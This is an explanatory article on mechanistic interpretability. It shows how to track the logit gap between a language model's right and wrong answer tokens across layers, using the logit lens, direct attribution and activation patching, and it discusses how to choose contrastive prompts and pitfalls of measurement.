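# Tracking the logit gap between right and wrong answers through a language model's layers

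## Answer scores, the residual stream and the gap between two answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Before each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, and it ordinarily writes a token with a high score. When the model gives a wrong answer, the wrong token has usually outscored the right one at some position. Researchers who track the logit gap follow the difference between those two scores through the network's layers. They usually compare a run that fails with one that succeeds to find the parts of the network that put the wrong token ahead. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's outputs from its internal computations.

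Tracking the logit gap suits failures in which the model can also produce the right answer. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) put the question "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model. The model chose 9.11 in all 1,000 trials with a question-and-answer layout and 9.8 in all 1,000 with a plainer one. The repeats add little to a single trial because the model was set to always take its top-scoring token. The failure is also narrow, since the model got three of four other pairs of decimals right in both layouts. Because the same weights produce both answers, the gap can be compared across the two runs to look for where they diverge and which components push towards the wrong answer.

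### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model on which much of this research began, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer adds to the vector at every token position, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers.

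Each layer has two parts. The attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, carry information between positions. A head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted mix of what their residual streams hold, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"; some authors write "feedforward layer") works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and runs each resulting number through a nonlinear function, which gives the activations of its neurons. Each neuron then adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by its activation. If x(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) the summed output of that layer's heads and m(l) the output of its MLP layer, then

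x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Heads, MLP layers and single neurons all count as components because each adds its output to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads within a layer work independently and that their outputs add up, which is hard to see from the usual way of writing the attention formula. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

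After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position, then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get scores. LayerNorm, the older form of normalisation, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Llama 2 and other newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The unembedding matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2. A token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of its vector with the normalised vector from the final position.

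A logit can be any number, positive or negative. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) split it into two factors: the final state's component in the direction of the token's unembedding vector, and the length of that vector. The length is the same on every input, so any change in a token's logit between prompts comes entirely from the final state.

Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If z(t) is the logit of token t, and S is the sum of exp(z) over the entire vocabulary, then

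p(t) = exp(z(t)) / S

The normalisation step is easy to get wrong. Common software returns the last hidden state with the final normalisation already applied, and Ruscio and Thompson normalised it a second time in an earlier version of their study. When they recomputed the logits from the doubly normalised state, the top token matched the model's actual top token in only 16 to 88% of cases, depending on the model. With a single normalisation, the match was 96 to 100%. This check used 50 prompts per model and is a sensible first step in any work of this kind.

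### The logit gap

The logit gap is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's:

gap = z(right) − z(wrong)

Many papers call this gap the logit difference, and it is positive when the right token has the higher logit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this definition on sentences that break off just before a name. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to", so the right name is Mary and the wrong one is John. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean gap of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

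Anything that raises both logits by the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged. For example, a head that only makes first names more likely at the end of Wang and colleagues' sentence raises the logits for Mary and John equally, so it has no effect on the gap. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) favour the measure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Their other reason is that the gap is nearly a linear function of the residual stream. It equals the dot product of the normalised final state with a fixed direction, the right token's unembedding vector minus the wrong token's. Since the final state is a sum of component outputs, the gap is nearly a sum of component contributions. It is not exactly a sum because the final normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, so each component's contribution also depends on the size of everything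 else in the stream.

The denominator of the softmax cancels as well. Taking logarithms gives log p(t) = z(t) − log S, and S is the same for every token, so

log p(right) − log p(wrong) = z(right) − z(wrong)

The gap is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds of the right answer over the wrong one, so the odds are exp(gap). A gap of 0 means the two tokens are equally probable. A gap of 1 makes the right token about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one, a gap of 2 about 7.4 times, and GPT-2 small's average gap of 3.56 about 35 times. Negative gaps give the same ratios in favour of the wrong token. Because the gap is continuous, it also shows when an intervention helps the right answer without making it the more probable of the two. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for? (2023)* argues for judging interventions by the gap rather than by the share of answers that flip.

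The gap can also be calculated from published probabilities, by taking the logarithm of their ratio. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave the token "Mos" a probability of 0.312 and "Saint" 0.244, so it wrote "Mos". The gap between "Saint" and "Mos" is log(0.244/0.312), or about −0.25. This gap understates the model's support for the correct answer, because the model also gave 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", both of which could have begun a correct answer. The correct openings together held about half of the probability, but the model picks a single token and does not add up the probabilities of different spellings.

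Near misses like this are common, though less so than the study's headline figure implies. Among nine instruction-tuned models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, between 16% and 47% of wrong answers came with a probability of at least 0.2 on some correct first token, and the share rose with model size. But in roughly four-fifths of these cases, the model wrote a correct first token and made its mistake later, for instance by writing Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith. The model wrote a wrong first token despite giving a correct one at least 0.2 probability in only 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers. When the first token is correct, the gap measured there would not reveal the error, so the researcher has to measure it at a later token.

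The gap also depends only on the two tokens being compared, so a positive gap does not guarantee that the model writes the right one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the right name almost always scored higher than the wrong one, but its average probability was only 49%. At odds of 35 to 1, the wrong name gets between one and two per cent, so most of the remaining probability must have gone to other tokens. Ruscio and Thompson deal with this by choosing as the rival whichever other token scores highest, among those that contain a letter or a digit. A negative gap then always means that some such token beat the right answer, but the rival can change from one prompt to the next.

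Here the gap is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, so a positive gap favours the right answer. Published figures don't all follow this convention. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, give the model a prompt which asserts that Google developed the iPhone, and they subtract the true token's logit from the false one's. Multiplying their figures by −1 gives the gap. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, study calculations in which a model writes a minus where a plus belongs, or the reverse. They track the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. Their figure equals the gap when the model wrote the right sign, and must be multiplied by −1 when it wrote the wrong one. (One of their appendices words the definition the opposite way; the conversion here follows the main text.) They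 count an error only when the wrong sign leads by at least 2, which corresponds to a gap of −2 or lower and makes the wrong sign at least 7.4 times as probable as the right one.

### Two tokens, two runs

The method combines two comparisons that are easy to confuse. One is between two tokens within a single run. Agarwal and colleagues trace a case where Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, had to compute the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, which is a long alternating sum. The model wrote "−" instead of "+" before the third term, which turned a contribution of −120 into +120. Every later step was correct, but the answer came out as 323 instead of 83. At the position just before the wrong sign, the logit of "+" minus the logit of "−" was negative.

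Some tokens start with a higher score than others whatever the question. Ruscio and Thompson split each gap into a part that comes from the average final state over all their prompts and a part specific to the prompt, and they link the first part to how often the tokens appear in ordinary text. A common wrong answer can therefore start with a higher score than a rare right one, before the question has had any influence.

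In the other comparison, between two runs on closely matched inputs, the head start cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other, provided both runs concern the same two tokens. Suppose, for example, that the gap is +1.5 in the run that succeeds and −0.5 in the run that fails. The difference to explain is 2. A layer that lowers the gap by 3 in both runs may seem responsible if we examine only the failing run, but it cannot explain why only that run failed. Sandoval's two layouts make a good pair in that the question is word for word the same. However, 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with the digit 9, so the gap at the first token of the answer cannot distinguish them.

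The researcher first finds one input on which the model succeeds and one on which it fails, and chooses the two answer tokens to compare. In both runs, the researcher measures the gap between the tokens' logits after every layer by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream (the logit lens). The researcher then divides the final gap into one contribution for each attention head and MLP layer (direct logit attribution). Both methods are observational, and they can attribute part of the gap to a component whose removal would change nothing. To test for a causal effect, the researcher swaps an activation from the succeeding run into the failing one, lets the remaining layers run, and measures how much of the gap is restored (activation patching). Finally, the researcher tests on fresh cases whether changing the suspected component corrects wrong answers and leaves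 right answers unchanged.

Researchers developed these tools on small models between 2020 and 2022. The logit lens appeared in 2020 in work on GPT-2, Elhage and colleagues studied networks of at most two layers, and Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small. Agarwal and colleagues use the tools to study errors in five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, but found that the interventions took too much compute on a model with 675 billion. The method cannot be used on closed commercial models because their internal activations are not available.

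## Choosing the two inputs and the two answer tokens

Comparing the two runs does not reveal a component that does the same thing in both, even if the model could not answer without it. A researcher's choice of inputs therefore limits what they can find. They also decide what counts as a failure when they choose the two answer tokens.

### Changing one detail of the prompt

The simplest way to make a pair of inputs is to change one detail of a prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda start from "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre shows which components handle the landmark and recall where it is. Translating the prompt into Italian shows which components handle the language, and asking for the country instead of the city shows which ones select the kind of fact. But a component that raises the scores of all place names after "is in"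 does so for both landmarks, so swapping them does not reveal it.

The choice of which words to edit matters even within one sentence. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used the same kind of sentence as Wang and colleagues, such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Three attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name, Mary, to the output. Zhang and Nanda's searches missed most of these heads when they edited the second "John", but almost every version of the search found all three when they edited the first "John" and "Mary".

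Many edits also change the right answer. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre makes "Paris" the correct completion, so the model may answer both prompts correctly. Comparing the two runs then identifies the components that track the landmark, which may not be the ones that go wrong when a model misplaces the Colosseum. To study an error, the researcher needs an edit that keeps the right answer the same but makes the model give the wrong one, as Sandoval's change of layout did for 9.8 and 9.11.

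If the edit does change the right answer, the sign of the gap needs care. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested models on 40 professions with prompts such as "The carpenter is somebody's grandmother. The carpenter is a", where the right answer is "woman". Changing "grandmother" to "grandfather" makes it "man". Suppose a model leans towards "man" for carpenters by an amount b whatever the prompt, and the cue adds c in favour of the word it supports. The two gaps are then

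grandmother: c − b
grandfather: c + b

With b = 1.5 and c = 1, the gap is −0.5 on the grandmother prompt, which the model gets wrong, and +2.5 on the grandfather prompt, which it gets right. Subtracting the first gap from the second leaves 2b, so the head start doubles and the effect of the cue cancels, but the researcher wants the opposite. Computing "woman" minus "man" in both runs gives c − b and −c − b, which differ by 2c. Zhang and Nanda also keep the order of the tokens fixed, for example "Paris" minus "Rome" in both runs. On the prompt whose right answer is "Rome", their value is the right-minus-wrong gap multiplied by −1.

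The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, which can differ even when the number of words is the same. Later steps swap activations position by position, so the seventh token must play the same role in both prompts. GPT-2 also adds a vector to each token that depends on its position, and an extra word changes that vector for every token after it. Zhang and Nanda used names that are single tokens, and collected 145 pairs of factual prompts for the same kind of replacement. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, reached only 49.0% accuracy on the factual prompts. Many of the clean runs therefore gave wrong answers, so anyone studying errors has to check the answer in each run before pairing it. When the lengths cannot match, the runs can still be compared at the final position, where the model predicts the answer in both.

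Another way round unequal lengths is to corrupt the prompt with noise. The researcher adds random numbers to the embeddings (the starting vectors) of the key tokens, typically with a spread three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. This keeps the length the same and needs no second prompt, but Zhang and Nanda found that it can point to different layers than token replacement does. They copied MLP outputs from the clean run of GPT-2 XL into the corrupted one, five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked around layer 16, while with token replacement the peak was hard to see. When they varied the number of layers copied at once, the noise peak was two to five times as high. In some arithmetic tasks on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, token replacement gave the sharper peak instead.

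Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in training. On ordinary sentences, the three name-copying heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Replacement switched the roles of the two names and left this pattern intact, whereas noise made the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that normally direct this attention closed the whole difference between the two runs' gaps after replacement (1.04, where 1 is full restoration), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one task on one small model, but it is a good reason to prefer replacement wherever the tokens line up.

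### Matching different prompts

Sometimes no small edit to the prompt turns a failure into a success. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, describe a prompt that asks for a Shakespearean travel itinerary for Japan without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls", where " and" would have followed the rule. A researcher could pair this failure with a different prompt on which the model obeyed the same ban.

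The comma may have been more likely in the first prompt even without the ban. Suppose that without the ban, the logit of " and" minus the logit of the comma would be −4 in the first prompt and −1 in the second, and that the ban adds 2 in each. The gaps become −2 and +1, so the model breaks the rule in the first prompt and obeys it in the second, although the ban had the same effect in both. In that case there would be no point in searching for a layer where the model lost the instruction, because the instruction's effect was no weaker in the first prompt.

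To prevent this, the researcher measures the forbidden token's probability in each prompt with the ban removed, then pairs failures with successes that have similar baseline probabilities. Because the pairs are matched on how strongly the model favoured the token without the ban, the comparison cannot show whether whatever made the token likely in the first place caused the failure, even when it is the main cause. Topic, wording and length still vary, so a single pair is weak evidence and the researcher has to average over many.

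Prompts matched only on the wrong token's baseline probability can still differ in the right token's. If the comma has a baseline probability of 0.5 in both prompts but " and" has 0.4 in one and 0.01 in the other, the baseline gaps are −0.2 and −3.9. Matching on the baseline gap is safer. With either method, failures without a comparable success drop out, and these will often be the prompts where the forbidden token was most likely.

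### Replaying the model's own wrong answer

In a long answer, the error can come hundreds of tokens into the model's own text. The researcher then feeds the transcript back to the model up to the token before the error (called teacher forcing) and reads the logits there. If the model always took its top-scoring token when it wrote the answer, the replay repeats the computation that produced the error, apart from rounding differences. If the model sampled its tokens, the wrong token may not have been its top choice. The gap could even be positive, meaning that the right token scored higher than the wrong one and the error was partly due to chance.

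The replay uses the same prompt and everything the model had already written, so an earlier decision that made the error likely, such as a confusing way of setting out a calculation, is part of the input and cannot show up as a cause. The successful run has to come from a different transcript. Agarwal and colleagues matched each wrong plus or minus sign with correct signs at the same kind of step in other solutions, such as the operator between two terms of a determinant. They could not choose which sign the model wrote, and 1,037 of the wrong signs were minuses and 491 were pluses, so they also split every group by sign. Otherwise, a component that writes minus signs could easily be mistaken for one that causes errors.

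### The bias from sorting by outcome

Sorting cases by whether the model succeeded introduces a further bias. Since the final gap is nearly a sum of component contributions, picking cases with a low total means picking cases in which the contributions happened to be low, including contributions that vary for reasons unrelated to the mistake under study. If the contributions are independent and normally distributed across prompts, the average contribution of component i among cases with gap g is

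μ(i) + (v(i) / v) × (g − μ)

where μ(i) and v(i) are the component's mean and variance over all cases, and μ and v are the mean and variance of the gap. Suppose the average gap is +1, the failures sit at −1, and one component accounts for 80% of the variance. In the failures, that component averages 1.6 below its usual level, and all the others together average 0.4 below theirs. A component that varies a lot on every prompt will therefore head the list of suspects, whether or not it has anything to do with ignoring an instruction or misreading a number. Requiring the wrong token to lead by a clear margin makes this worse, because it moves g further from the average.

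Sorting by a property of the input avoids the problem. Hu and colleagues did this with 62 questions about capital cities. In 42 of them, the wrong answer was the state's or country's largest city, a tempting mistake (Chicago for Illinois, whose capital is Springfield). In the other 20, it was a city few people would confuse with the capital (Marseilles for France). The grouping didn't depend on the model's answers. Agarwal and colleagues instead used one batch of cases to choose which layers to test and another batch to test them. This guards against chance findings but doesn't catch a bias that affects both batches.

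### Finding the deciding token in a long answer

A short factual question has an obvious place to measure the gap, but in failed code or a long, faulty derivation, someone has to decide which token caused the failure. Tan and colleagues built a procedure for choosing that token and applied it to failures of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (acting as an agent in a simulated environment), MATH (mathematics problems) and EvalPlus (writing code).

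Four language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking) each received the prompt and the failed answer with its tokens numbered, and named the earliest token at which the answer went wrong. When at least two agreed, human annotators checked the choice. Which token counts as the earliest depends on a convention. On GAIA2, where inputs averaged 12,374 tokens, the instructions were to pick the token that commits the agent to a wrong action and ignore earlier speculation.

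At least two of the four models named exactly the same token in 56% of MATH failures, 57% of EvalPlus failures and 74% of IFEval failures. Allowing a difference of three tokens raised this to between 87% and 89%, compared with the 1% to 8% expected by chance. Annotators approved between 86% and 97% of the choices under the looser standard. But a three-token difference matters for the logit gap, because the model is choosing between different words at each position. The measured gap therefore depends heavily on where the annotators finally placed the token, which the agreement figures do not measure. The figures also exclude GAIA2, which has the longest transcripts.

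Tan and colleagues then needed a right token for the same position. They went down the model's ten highest-scoring tokens and took the first that would lead to a correct answer. If none would, they looked at the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and if that failed they supplied a token themselves. In one coding failure, the function had to list the even digits between a and b regardless of which was larger, but after "range" the model wrote "(a" where it needed "(min". The researchers' rule is that substituting the right token must actually restore a correct trajectory, though their step-by-step description requires only a token that "would plausibly lead to a more correct continuation".

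Finally, the wrong token's logit had to exceed the right token's by more than 1. This is a gap below −1 when the gap is right minus wrong, but Tan and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. Running the same model at a different numerical precision can produce differences of up to about 0.5, which is below this threshold.

The procedure eliminated most failures. The table gives the shares that Tan and colleagues kept and lost at each stage.

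| Benchmark | Failures | Kept | Answer never ended | No deciding token | No right token | Lead of 1 logit or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% | 17.3% | 0% | 67.3% | 1.9% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% | 12% | 5% | 68% | 0% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 37.7% | 13.3% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% | 0% | 43.3% | 36.8% | 0% |

The kept cases come to about 196 of 926 failures, or 21%. The reported figures are inconsistent: the shares for IFEval add up to 107%, and an appendix gives 57 as the total number of kept cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, while the percentages imply about 145. These inconsistencies don't change the overall pattern. Except on EvalPlus, the main obstacle was that no token would correct the answer.

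The procedure discards most failures, and those it keeps are more likely to be slips than gaps in the model's knowledge. It keeps a failure only if changing a single token leads to a correct answer, which excludes problems the model has no idea how to solve. It also excludes answers that go wrong gradually over several steps, a limit that Tan and colleagues acknowledge. The 1-logit threshold removes near ties as well, which made up 13.3% of the MATH failures.

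Any explanation of model failures based on the kept cases therefore covers about a fifth of failures. If 80% of the kept IFEval failures shared a cause, that cause would explain at least 17% of all IFEval failures, and 96% if every discarded failure shared it too. The kept cases alone can't show where in this range the true figure lies.

Tan and colleagues tried three alternative right tokens for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten input tokens that contributed most to the wrong answer stayed the same. This suggests that the choice among several plausible right tokens matters only moderately, but it is little evidence about failures for which nobody could find one. The deciding token also depends on the particular transcript. When Tan and colleagues repeated 21 IFEval cases with the model's "thinking" mode on, so that it reasoned at length before answering, the pair of tokens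 changed in four cases, and in a fifth the answer never ended.

### Answers of several tokens

If the two answers begin with the same token, the researcher can add the shared opening to the prompt and measure the logit gap between the first tokens that differ. For 9.8 and 9.11, the shared opening is "9.", and the next token is 8 for one answer and 11 or 1 for the other, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens.

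Answers that start differently can still be several tokens long. Hu and colleagues compare only the first token of each, so both scores come from a single run. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. Suppose the right answer's first token has probability 0.3 and its second has 0.9, for a total of 0.27, while the wrong answer's tokens have 0.5 and 0.2, for a total of 0.10. The first-token gap is log(0.3/0.5), or about −0.5, but the whole-answer gap is log(0.27/0.10), or about +1.0. A model that always picks its most likely token would start with the wrong answer, so the first-token gap is the one that explains the error.

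The whole-answer ratio is also harder to trace through the layers because the second tokens follow different texts. Their scores come from different final states, so the softmax denominators no longer cancel.

Chat-tuned models may open with a phrase such as "The answer is". The logit gap at the first position would then be between two tokens that the model was not about to write. Hu and colleagues tested only base models, which have had no such tuning, because tuning can move probability to tokens unrelated to the answer.

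### Logit gap, probability or KL divergence

The logit gap compares only two tokens, so it can miss changes in the probabilities of the others. The invented figures below illustrate this with a three-token vocabulary. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a run's whole probability distribution has moved from that of the succeeding run. It is the sum over all tokens t of p(t) × log(p(t)/q(t)), where p(t) is the probability of token t in the succeeding run and q(t) is its probability in the other run.

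| Run | Right | Wrong | Third | Gap | Probability of right | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeding | 12 | 10 | 9 | +2 | 84% | 0 |
| Right answer fell | 9 | 10 | 9 | −1 | 21% | 0.91 |
| Wrong answer rose | 12 | 13 | 9 | −1 | 27% | 0.81 |
| Third token took over | 13 | 10 | 16 | +3 | 5% | 2.74 |

The gap is larger in the last run than in the successful run, yet in the last run the model gives the third token a probability of 95%. The two runs above it have the same gap, but in one the model lost the right answer, and in the other it kept the right answer while something promoted the wrong one. These probably call for different explanations, so the researcher has to look at the two logits separately. Raw logits need a reference point because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The researcher can subtract the average logit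 over the vocabulary to provide one.

KL divergence detects the takeover by a third token, but it barely distinguishes the two middle runs. It also gives no direction, since changes towards and away from the right answer both count as distance, and it grows with changes unrelated to either answer.

Probability is the easiest measure to read, but it distorts the size of effects. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 27% to 73% or from 0.1% to 0.7%, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda showed that this can hide a component completely. Wang and colleagues had identified two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the right name's logit. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name's probability was already only 0.03 on average, so no component could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022. Zhang and Nanda counted a head only if its effect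 was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a drop of at least 0.027, so measuring probability missed this head. The logit gap and KL divergence both detected it. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and measuring probability missed both heads.

The choice of measure also changed where GPT-2 XL seemed to recall facts. Zhang and Nanda compared the summed effects of restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject (the landmark, for example) with the summed effects at its middle tokens. With token replacement, the last token's total was 4.33 times the middle tokens' total when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit gap. A researcher using probability would have concluded that recall happens mostly at the last token, but the logit gap gives much weaker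 evidence for that.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit gap. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree but still advise computing several, because an intervention that damages a failing model can raise the gap as if it had repaired the model. Suppose the gap is +2 in the succeeding run and −4 in the failing one, and an intervention scrambles the failing run so badly that the model no longer prefers either token. The gap rises to 0, two-thirds of the way to the succeeding run, although the intervention restored nothing. Checking the right token's own probability helps detect this. If the scrambled model spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the right token would get 0.002%.

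## Reading the gap after every layer

The final gap does not show which layers produced it. To find out, researchers measure the gap after every layer, as if the model had to answer at that point, usually with the logit lens. In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) converted the residual stream from the middle layers of GPT-2 into logits, using the same steps that the model applies at the end. The early layers gave nonsense or loose guesses at the right kind of word, and the guesses mostly improved with depth. After "an aut", for instance, the top guess was at first "oreceptor" and later "oregressive", which was correct.

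### From one run to a gap curve

Let u(t) be the unembedding vector of token t, Norm the final normalisation and x(l) the residual stream after layer l. The logit of token t after layer l, and the gap there, are

z(t, l) = u(t) · Norm(x(l))

gap(l) = (u(right) − u(wrong)) · Norm(x(l))

The researcher runs the succeeding prompt once and saves the residual stream after every layer, at the position just before the answer. The formula gives one gap per layer, and plotting these gaps against the layer number gives the gap curve. The researcher then does the same for the failing prompt, using the same two tokens. At the last layer, each curve has to match the gap in the model's actual output. If it doesn't, the software has probably normalised the last state already, which is the mistake Ruscio and Thompson made. The method needs only one ordinary run per prompt and a few multiplications per layer.

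### Which scale to divide by

The final normalisation divides a vector by its own size, which changes from layer to layer. In a model with RMSNorm, let s(l) be the root mean square of x(l), and let d be u(right) − u(wrong) with the learned scale already multiplied in. The logit lens gives

gap(l) = d · x(l) / s(l)

The researcher can instead divide every layer by the size of the final vector, s(L):

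fixed(l) = d · x(l) / s(L)

Both curves end at the model's real gap. With the fixed scale, the step from one layer to the next is d · (a(l) + m(l)) / s(L), where a(l) and m(l) are what the layer's heads and MLP wrote. All the layers share the same divisor, so these steps are the layers' own contributions, and together with any gap in the starting vector they add up to the final gap. When each layer has its own scale, the step is

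gap(l) − gap(l−1) = d · (a(l) + m(l)) / s(l) + d · x(l−1) × (1/s(l) − 1/s(l−1))

Everything after the plus sign comes from rescaling what earlier layers wrote. The steps still sum to the end point, as the steps of any curve do, but they no longer measure what each layer added. Suppose d · x is 6 and the scale is 2, so the gap is 3. If the next layer writes only in directions unrelated to either answer and the scale grows to 3, the gap falls to 2, and the layer seems to have lowered the gap by one logit. With a fixed scale of 4, the gap is 1.5 both before and after that layer.

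A layer's own scale is the right one for learning what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. Hu and colleagues use it, as do most published studies. Measuring how much each layer contributed requires the fixed scale. With RMSNorm, the gap has the same sign under both scales at every layer, because both scales are positive. LayerNorm also adds a learned offset, which shifts the gap by the same amount at every layer, so the gap can have different signs under the two scales when the rest of it is small.

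The paired runs may also end with vectors of different sizes. A layer that adds the same vector in both runs then seems to contribute more in the run with the smaller final vector. Using one run's scale for both removes this effect, but the other run's curve no longer ends exactly at its real gap.

### Divergence layer, crossing layer and peak

An invented four-layer model shows how to read a pair of curves. Both runs use the same fixed scale, and the starting vectors contribute nothing to the gap.

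| Layer | Succeeding run adds | Its gap | Failing run adds | Its gap | Difference between the gaps | Part arising at this layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.2 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.5 | 1.7 | +1.4 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | +1.3 | 3.0 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −1.8 | −0.8 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

Layer 3 accounts for 1.9 of the 3.3 difference between the two runs. It raises the gap in the succeeding run and lowers it in the failing run, where the right answer is still ahead by 1.0 afterwards. Layer 4 accounts for 1.3. Someone who saw only the failing run would blame layer 4, because it lowers the gap by 1.8 there and puts the wrong answer ahead, but it also lowers the gap by 0.5 in the succeeding run.

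The divergence layer is the first layer at which the two curves differ by more than a chosen threshold. Here it is layer 2 with a threshold of 0.05, layer 3 with 0.5, and layer 4 with 2.5, so a divergence layer means little without its threshold. One way to choose the threshold is to measure how far apart the curves of two successful runs usually are.

The crossing layer is the first layer from which the gap keeps its final sign, and the peak is the layer with the highest gap. The failing run peaks at layer 2, diverges at layer 3 and crosses at layer 4. The succeeding run crosses at layer 1 and peaks at layer 3.

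The crossing layer also depends on any head start one token has. Suppose the wrong token is more common, and the starting vector lowers the gap by 1.2 in both runs. The failing curve becomes −1.0, 0.4, −0.2, −2.0, and its crossing layer moves from 4 to 3 even though every layer adds exactly what it added before. The divergence layer does not change, because both curves shift by the same amount.

Hu and colleagues use a form of the crossing layer called "time to decision", the first layer from which the right answer stays ahead. (Their printed formula takes the last such layer, which would always be the final layer.) They also measure "change of mind", which is the wrong answer's largest lead minus any lead it still has at the end. Across 18 language models, both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, except that "change of mind" was not higher in the gender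 and logic tasks. On the capital-city questions, OLMo-2 13B favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the correct capital later. GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, and Llama-3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout. The wrong answer can be ahead in the middle layers of a run that ends correctly, so such a lead in a failing run doesn't by itself explain the failure.

### Right answers that fade in the upper layers

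Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used the logit lens to study models that copy mistakes from their prompts. They gave models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task and then a new item to label. The example labels were either correct or consistently wrong, with each class given another class's label, so that every positive review was marked negative, for example. They measured accuracy at each layer for 11 models and 14 datasets.

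In early layers, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt, but it then kept rising after correct examples and fell after false ones. Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the layer where the difference in accuracy first reaches half its final value. By the same rule, the critical layer of the four-layer toy model is layer 3, where the difference of 2.0 first exceeds half its final value of 3.3. In GPT-J, the critical layer was between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets.

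Halawi and colleagues then removed the layers after layer 16 from GPT-J. This raised its average accuracy after false examples from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered its accuracy after correct ones by 1.5 points. Removing late layers raised accuracy after false examples by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and by 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model. The standard errors were about 1.5 points, so the effect is well established only for GPT-J. Removing only GPT-J's late attention heads worked nearly as well as removing whole layers, while removing only the late MLP layers had almost no effect.

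Five heads, less than 1.5% of the total in GPT-J, accounted for much of this. Halawi and colleagues chose them on a toy dataset because they attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. Disabling them reduced the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of prompt by 38.9% on average, while disabling five random heads barely helped. The heads favoured the false label over the true one by an average of 6.5 logits, or −6.5 when measured as right minus wrong. Halawi and colleagues normalised each head's output by its own size, not by the size of the full residual stream, so 6.5 is not the amount by which a head moved the final gap.

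*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a more extreme version. Each prompt contained eight labelled examples and then a description of a dog to label, such as "barks, fetches sticks". When the eight labels were a mixture of "dog" and "cat", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat" in 51% to 86% of cases. When all eight labels were "cat", the figure fell to between 0% and 12%.

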